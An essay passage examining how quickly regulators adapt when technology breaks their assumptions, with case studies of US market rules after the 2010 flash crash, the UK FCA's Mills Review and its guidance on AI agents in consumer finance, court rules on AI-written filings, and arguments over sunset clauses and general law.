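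An indicator can mislead even when nobody is dishonest. Suppose half of all cases take six months and half take 18, so that the average is a year. Among cases filed nine months ago, only the quick ones have finished, and their average is six months. A court that looked only at those finished cases would think it had become twice as fast, perhaps even while new cases were rising sharply. Shah and Levy avoid this by giving every case the same number of days to finish. Their court-log data also had a gap in the last quarter of 2024, which made represented cases look less active than they were. A trigger needs a rule for missing data so that regulators don't mistake a gap for an improvement.

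Whoever has to pay for the review has a reason to avoid it. An understaffed agency may set the trigger high or choose the data series that has stayed lowest. People who profit from a failed assumption can press for the agency to stop collecting the statistic, which attracts even less attention than blocking a new law. A regulator can make this harder by publishing the raw figures so outsiders can apply their own triggers. Shah and Levy could do their work only because the courts had released data about self-represented litigants for decades.

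## Whether oversight has changed in time

Even after the figures show that an assumption has failed, someone has to change the rule. American regulators introduced a stopgap within five weeks of the flash crash of May 2010, but took ten years to start running the database they wanted for investigating future crashes.

### What "in time" means

Oversight changes in time if the change takes effect before the harm has happened again or become hard to reverse. This standard allows one failure because regulators rarely act before the first, but it is too lenient when the first failure does permanent damage, as it did to the sub-postmasters who went to prison. The one-cent trades of 6 May were easier to reverse, since exchanges could cancel them the same evening.

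A change to oversight can come in time and still be a bad one. If the harm does not recur afterward, that does not prove the change prevented it, since the harm might not have recurred anyway.

Known failures are a biased sample, because safeguards that adapt quietly don't make the news. For example, no inquiry followed when a Massachusetts court accepted a typed name at the end of an email as a signature. Suppose AI undermines 100 safeguards, and officials repair 70 before anyone is hurt, 20 fail publicly, and 10 fail unnoticed. Someone who studies only the 20 public failures will conclude that oversight always comes too late, although it was in time for most of the 100. The 10 unnoticed failures have the opposite effect, because missing them makes oversight look more successful than it was. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the cases below can show how long each kind of repair takes but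 not how often repairs are late.

Some adaptation also happens without a plan. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024) give the example of British pedestrians, who became more careful around cars. But they also credit speed limits and safety campaigns for the fall in deaths, and they think adaptation usually goes better with deliberate effort.

### American share markets after May 2010

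The SEC and the exchanges made most of their changes in response to the flash crash, and some in response to later breakdowns.

| Measure | What it does | Took effect | Time since the flash crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stock pauses | Stop trading in a share for five minutes after a 10% move within five minutes | June 2010, for the largest companies | 5 weeks |
| Ban on stub quotes | Makes market makers quote prices near the current one | December 2010 | 7 months |
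| Market-access rule | Makes brokers check orders automatically before sending them | July 2011, with some parts in November | 14 months |
| Limits on price moves | Block trades too far from the average price of the last five minutes | From April 2013 | 2 years 11 months |
| System-integrity rules | Make exchanges test their systems and report breakdowns | November 2015 | 5 years 6 months |
| Consolidated audit trail | Records every order and trade in one place | June 2020, when brokers began reporting | 10 years 1 month |

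The pauses came quickly because the exchanges wrote the rules for them and already knew how to halt trading in a single stock. The SEC only had to approve the rules, which it first did as a trial for companies in the S&P 500. By August 2011 the exchanges had extended the pauses to almost all stocks.

The SEC already had a draft of the market-access rule when the crash made it urgent. It had proposed the rule in January 2010, four months before the crash, because some brokers were letting customers send orders straight to an exchange without any checks.

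The audit trail took longest even though the SEC proposed it less than three weeks after the crash. Investigators had been piecing together what happened from the separate records of many exchanges and brokers. In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges, which compete with each other, to design and build a single database. It approved their plan in November 2016. The first contractor missed its deadline, and the exchanges replaced it in 2019. They have also fought with brokers over who should pay, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding arrangement.

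The length of these delays therefore depended much more on how many organisations had to build something together, and whether they agreed on how to pay for it, than on how soon the SEC noticed the problem.

### How the new rules performed

On 16 June 2010, mistaken trades roughly doubled the price of the Washington Post Company's shares and set off the first single-stock pause. The pause worked as designed, but it began only after those trades had gone through.

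Limits on price moves now keep a share from falling to one cent in a second. Shares in a large company normally can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Because the band moves with the average, a share can still lose a lot of value over an hour.

The exchanges introduced the limits in stages, so researchers could compare shares that had them with shares that didn't yet. Brogaard and Roshak (2016) made this comparison in *Prices and Price Limits* and found that extreme price movements became rarer and smaller. This is good evidence about ordinary days, when only a few shares are in trouble at once.

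On 24 August 2015, American shares opened much lower after Chinese shares fell sharply overnight. The limits stopped trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many of the shares in the baskets hadn't opened or had stopped trading, so dealers couldn't tell what the funds were worth, and many stayed out of the market. One fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by more than 20% when the index was down by about 5%.

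The limits also slowed the recovery. After a pause, a fund often reopened at a price far too low, and the new band formed around that price. When buyers returned, the price hit the upper edge of the band and trading stopped again.

The pauses and limits came in time by the definition above, because they were in force before the next crash of this kind, and they prevented a repeat of the one-cent trades. But they relied on dealers being able to value a fund while some of the shares it held weren't trading. The audit trail did not come in time. The SEC's staff took four months to publish their analysis of that morning, almost as long as in 2010, though careful analysis takes time with any data.

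The exchanges also revised the market-wide halts in 2013. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again at 13%, and the market closes for the day at 20%. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the index reached the first threshold on four days but never reached the second. The halts may have calmed people down. However, the bad news arrived over days, and the original halts were also suited to a crash that slow. March 2020 is therefore little evidence of how the revised halts would work in a crash that lasts ten minutes.

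Automatic safeguards can break down like any other software. On 3 June 2024, more than eight years after the system-integrity rules took effect, a fault in the system that distributes the price limits affected dozens of companies. Some Berkshire Hathaway shares, which cost more than $600,000 each, sold for $185.10 before the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading and cancelled the sales.

The market-access rule had been fully in force for eight months when Knight Capital's software ran out of control, but Knight hadn't obeyed it. An accident in London better shows what such checks can do. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup meant to sell $58 million of shares and entered an order for $444 billion. Automatic checks immediately blocked $255 billion of it, more than half. Another check relied on the trader reading a pop-up box of 711 warnings, but most were visible only by scrolling down, and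 the trader clicked past them. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest.

The system-integrity rules wouldn't have helped at Knight, because they cover exchanges and other central systems but not ordinary brokers. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the rules to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

### British consumer finance before a crisis

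Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises firms that sell financial products to the public, has started earlier, before any known disaster involving AI agents that manage people's money. Its board asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to examine how AI could change consumer finance by 2030. He collected views in January and February 2026 and published his report on 6 July, according to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026). Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) notes that MPs had criticised regulators first, so the FCA had some prompting.

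British financial rules protect consumers on two assumptions. One is that a licensed firm is responsible for any advice or transaction. The FCA calls the boundary around activities that need a licence the "perimeter", and a customer who gets bad advice from outside it may have nowhere to complain. The other assumption is that the customer will read about a product and then agree or refuse, which is why firms have to explain their products clearly. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) says the framework suits "decisions made by people, approved by people".

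Mills ranks uses of AI by how much the human still does. At the first two levels, a person uses AI as a tool or works alongside it. At the third, the AI recommends something and the person decides. At the fourth, the AI prepares an action and the person approves it. At the fifth, the AI acts by itself within limits while the person watches.

He expects different rules to come under strain at different levels. The perimeter already has problems at the third, because a chatbot that recommends a pension is doing something very like regulated advice, but its maker may have no licence. The Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for customers, works well until the fourth level, as does the rule that a named senior manager must answer for each part of a firm. By the fifth level, a customer who agreed once, months ago, may have little idea what the agent is doing today.

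Only 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, while 26% trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice. The assumption that a licensed firm gives the advice is therefore likely to fail before the assumption that the customer makes the decision.

Payments are an example of the second problem. Mills writes that existing payment frameworks "assume human approval". Suppose a customer tells an agent to book a train to Cardiff this evening for up to £60, and the agent buys a £55 ticket for tomorrow. A bank generally has to refund a payment that its customer didn't authorise. This customer authorised the agent to spend up to £60 on a ticket, but not on one for tomorrow. The present rules don't make clear whether the loss falls on the customer, the bank, the train company or the agent's maker.

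Mills made seven recommendations:

- review the perimeter within three to six months, including how people use general-purpose chatbots for financial decisions;
- coordinate better with other regulators, in Britain and abroad;
- monitor the move to more autonomous AI, and adapt the rules as it happens;
- expand the FCA's AI Lab so that it can assess new models;
- set standards for how agents identify themselves, prove their authority and are held to account;
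- use AI to supervise firms and look for problems across the whole market;
- develop a public-interest AI service that helps people manage their money.

Mills comes close to the method of writing down assumptions and choosing indicators for them. He names the assumptions and proposes things to monitor, such as how much consumers rely on AI and how far firms have moved along his scale. But he doesn't set a value at which the FCA must act, saying only that the thresholds for intervention should focus on "observed consumer harm, market distortion or regulatory arbitrage". If the FCA waits until it observes harm, it will act too late for the first victims. It could instead commit to settling who pays for agents' mistakes before, say, 5% of adults let an agent make payments for them.

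Mills concludes that the overall framework is sound, and firms told him much the same, asking for clearer guidance on the existing rules rather than new ones. Firms would have to pay to comply with new rules, so their satisfaction isn't strong evidence that the framework is sound. But Mills also told the Financial Times that the FCA would need greater authority to keep up with AI, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026).

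### The FCA's response

Hughes (2026) reported in *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution* that in September 2026 the FCA was still considering whether to review the regulatory perimeter. The FCA's position is that people who use general-purpose chatbots aren't receiving regulated advice. Gareth Fatchett, a solicitor, disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026). If he is right, the FCA may not need to move the perimeter, because it could enforce the law it already has.

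On 19 October Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said the regulator was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). She wanted reports of major incidents to include serious AI failures and near misses. Near misses would be especially useful to report, because they can show that an assumption is failing before anyone loses money. Rusu also promised work on a framework for agents' identity and authority, but the FCA gave no deadline.

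*FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) reports that her most immediate request was for AI companies to add "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to financial information and advice. In an FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated. In a separate survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% knew that they would have no formal way to seek redress if a general-purpose chatbot gave them bad investment advice. A disclaimer might correct these beliefs, but it gives customers no protection. It also works only if they read it and think about it, which they may do even less once an agent handles the transaction.

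The FCA published its expectations for agents on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). They cover banks, technology companies and social media platforms. A company whose agent moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions needs to check whether it requires a licence. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reports that some products will need one at launch and others will need one later. Calling the company a technology provider does not change whether it needs a licence.

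Licensed firms stay responsible for the AI they use, even if they bought it from someone else. They also have to prepare for customers who send agents to deal with them. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) says a firm should work out how it will know when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has allowed the agent to do, and whether to accept the agent's payments.

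The FCA has also given consumers advice. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes two options: approving each transaction or letting the agent act within limits. People who approve 20 transactions a day will probably stop reading them, as they did with online consent forms. A limit of £50 per payment would still let an agent that makes 40 payments a day spend £2,000, so a daily limit would be safer. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA followed up on 30 November with examples of good and poor practice, and said that agents need clear limits.

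Most of this tells firms how existing law applies to them. That has some value, because a company can no longer say it didn't realise it might need a licence. But the FCA has postponed the hardest question, which is who pays when an agent makes a mistake. It plans a "policy sprint" with firms and technology companies but hasn't set a date. The period Mills suggested for the perimeter review ends on 6 January 2027.

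The FCA may still be in time. In the larger survey, 20% of consumers said they would probably or definitely use an AI tool that acted by itself within preset instructions. If even half of them did so before the FCA settled the question, millions of people would learn the answer from their banks through individual disputes.

### The SEC's withdrawn proposal

The SEC also tried to act before a crisis, and went much further. American brokers can deal with many conflicts of interest by disclosing them, but this protects customers only if they can understand the disclosure and allow for it. A broker can test thousands of prompts and layouts in its trading app to learn which ones make users trade more often, even if the extra trading benefits only the broker. In July 2023 the SEC argued that disclosure might not protect people from this, and proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to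 "eliminate, or neutralize the effect of" such conflicts.

The commissioners voted three to two for the proposal. Critics objected that it covered almost any technology a firm might use to predict or guide what investors do, which could include an ordinary spreadsheet. The SEC, under new leadership, withdrew it and 13 other proposals on 12 June 2025.

A binding rule needs more political support than a statement of expectations, and it may not get enough without a disaster. The SEC's broad definition also gave nearly every firm in the industry a reason to object. The FCA avoided such opposition by adding hardly any new obligations. Neither regulator has yet shown that it prevented any harm. The SEC's withdrawal didn't leave investors without protection, because American brokers still have a general duty to act in their customers' best interest when they recommend an investment.

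### Finance, courts and journalism compared

| Episode | First clear sign | First stopgap | Lasting rule | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices that collapse in minutes (US) | May 2010 | Single-stock pauses, June 2010 | Limits on price moves, from April 2013 | How to trade funds when their shares have stopped trading |
| Runaway software at a broker (US) | August 2012 | None, since the market-access rule already applied | No system-integrity rule for brokers | Whether large brokers should meet the exchanges' standards |
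| AI agents in consumer finance (UK) | No major failure yet | FCA expectations, November 2026 | None | Who needs a licence, and who pays for mistakes |
| Invented citations (US federal courts) | May 2023 | Orders by individual judges, from May 2023 | Tenth Circuit certificate, from January 2027 | Whether other courts will follow |
| AI evidence without an expert (US federal courts) | Disputed | None | None, as Rule 707 has stalled | Whether the problem is common enough for a rule |
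| Faulty computer evidence (England) | 2009, when the press reported sub-postmasters' complaints | None | None by the end of 2025 | What should replace the presumption that computers work |
| More lawsuits without lawyers (US federal courts) | January 2025 | None for all courts | None | How much of the rise AI caused |
| Errors in AI-written news | January 2023 | Newsrooms' own rules, from 2023 | EU disclosure rule, which exempts articles that a person has reviewed | Publishers that belong to no press council |

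Stopgaps came fastest where everyone had to go through someone with the power to refuse, such as an exchange that can reject trades or a judge who can reject briefs. In May 2023, within weeks of the discovery of the fake cases in *Mata*, a federal judge in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify that they had checked any AI-written text. No one has similar power over what newspapers publish, and there are good reasons not to give it to anyone.

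Lasting rules took about three years in the share market and more than three and a half in the Tenth Circuit. In the meantime, the stopgap in the share market limited the damage, but the Texas judge's order did little in the courts because lawyers in other courtrooms never saw it.

The response to the Post Office's faulty evidence was by far the slowest, perhaps partly because of who was harmed. The flash crash frightened large investors and made headlines the same day. The sub-postmasters lived in different towns, many believed they were the only ones with a problem, and courts had branded them thieves. People harmed by consumer AI agents could be similarly isolated, each with a small loss and no contact with the others. Eight episodes are far too few to prove any of this, and the table includes only episodes that somebody noticed.

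### Rules with a planned revision

The limits on price moves began in 2013 as a one-year trial. The SEC and the exchanges repeatedly extended the trial, changing the details along the way, and made the limits permanent only in 2019. Because the trial kept coming up for renewal, someone had to review the limits regularly. By January 2017, 17 months after the trading halts of August 2015, the SEC had approved changes to how shares reopen after a pause. Such a public failure might have led to repairs anyway, but it helped that everyone already expected the rule to change.

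Lawmakers can plan for revision by scheduling a review, setting an expiry date, or specifying a trigger. If nobody acts, a scheduled review leaves the old rule in place, an expiry date ends it, and a trigger leaves it in place until the trigger's condition is met.

American regulators have seldom used any of these well. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, looked for environmental, health and safety programmes that both collected new evidence about their own rules and revised the rules in response. They found only a handful, including the national limits on air pollution, which the Environmental Protection Agency must by law review every five years. It completed reviews of the limits for airborne particles in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, about every eight years on average. The 1997 review followed a lawsuit by the American Lung Association. Although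 the reviews were late, the limits became stricter as the evidence of harm grew.

Newer evidence suggests that little has changed. In 2020 the US Department of Health and Human Services used software to search its regulations and reported that nobody had edited 85% of those dating from before 1990. Some of them probably didn't need editing, but the search also found nearly 300 references to rules that no longer existed, so nobody had been checking carefully. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, was still recommending that agencies plan regular reviews of their rules.

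In January 2021 the health department adopted a drastic solution of its own, under which most of its regulations would expire unless it reviewed them on a fixed schedule, usually every ten years. A new administration withdrew the plan in 2022 before it took effect. Under the plan, an understaffed department could have lost a useful safety rule just because staff hadn't reviewed it in time.

Expiry dates also change who benefits from delay. Hacker argued that people who profit when a permanent rule goes out of date only have to block attempts to update it. With an expiry date, delay instead helps the rule's opponents, who only have to block its renewal. In April 2025 President Trump ordered several agencies to add expiry dates to many energy regulations as part of a campaign to reduce their number. An expiry date therefore suits a stopgap whose supporters are strong enough to renew it, such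 as the exchanges' price limits, but is riskier for a rule that protects scattered consumers.

Another weakness of fixed schedules is that AI can change a lot between reviews. The European Union's AI Act required the European Commission to consider every year whether to change its lists of banned and high-risk uses, which is frequent by legal standards. But if the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, the rate Breeden gave for 2024, it grows eightfold between yearly reviews. A trigger can prompt a review sooner, provided that somebody collects the figures often enough. According to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, Breeden has also warned that regulators must keep asking whether rules that don't mention particular technologies are still sufficient, but regulators can easily postpone that question if it has no date or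 threshold attached.

### The case for general law

Some lawyers think that the search for timely new rules is a mistake. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson describes a cycle in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church, for example, called the printing press a "divine art" before turning against it. He argues that legislators can't know enough about a new technology to write good rules for it, and that American agencies must take so many steps to change a regulation that they often don't bother. He concludes that changes in the law should be "rare, modest, and general", and that judges should apply old principles such as fraud and negligence to new cases.

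Judges can recognise that an assumption has failed. In the nineteenth century, someone injured by a badly made product could usually sue only the person who had sold it to them. That rule was reasonable when people bought from the maker. In 1916 New York's highest court let Donald MacPherson sue Buick over injuries he suffered when a wooden wheel on his car collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that precedents "drawn from the days of travel by stage coach" no longer fitted. The court did not need new legislation to make this change, and courts later applied the principle to products that did not exist in 1916.

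The principle spread slowly, though, because each state's courts had to wait for a suitable case. Mississippi adopted it only in 1966, which by the definition used here was much too late for anyone injured there in the meantime.

There is also evidence that early rules do harm. Dickinson gives the example of a Mississippi law that makes social media platforms verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a small network, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another small network, said it didn't have the means to comply. Larger competitors can afford the checks. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) estimates that Europe's data protection law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps may have had little value. The law is also general and applies to paper files as well as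 apps, so its effects show that regulation can be expensive even when it isn't aimed at a particular technology.

The bigger problem for Dickinson's argument is that judges can act only when somebody sues. That works for a defamed radio host or a man with a broken wheel, but it works badly when the harm is spread thinly, as with landlords' software that raises many rents slightly, or when the victim never finds out. It can't work where the remedy has to arrive within seconds. After the flash crash, a court could have awarded damages to someone who had sold a $40 share for a cent, but only a rule built into the exchanges' computers could have stopped the sale.

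If agencies find permanent regulations hard to change, as Dickinson suggests, that is also a reason to try a rule first in a short trial, as the exchanges did. Dickinson himself doesn't recommend such trials.

British consumer finance combines the two approaches. The Consumer Duty is general and doesn't mention AI, but a regulator enforces it, so customers don't have to sue first. The FCA's chair said that relying on such principles "has been critical" to keeping pace with change. The duty applies to any technology a licensed firm uses, but its weakness is that it doesn't apply to an unlicensed company whose chatbot gives much the same advice. Licensed firms complained to Mills that they can't offer recommendations as personal as a chatbot's.

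Extending the licence requirement to chatbots would close that gap, but it could entrench the largest companies, as Dickinson fears. OpenAI and Google could easily afford a licence, but a start-up with a better and cheaper adviser might not. The FCA could reduce this risk by licensing only agents that move money and requiring something simpler, such as error reports, from those that only give information. It would then need to check whether people lose more by acting on bad advice themselves than through payments their agents make.
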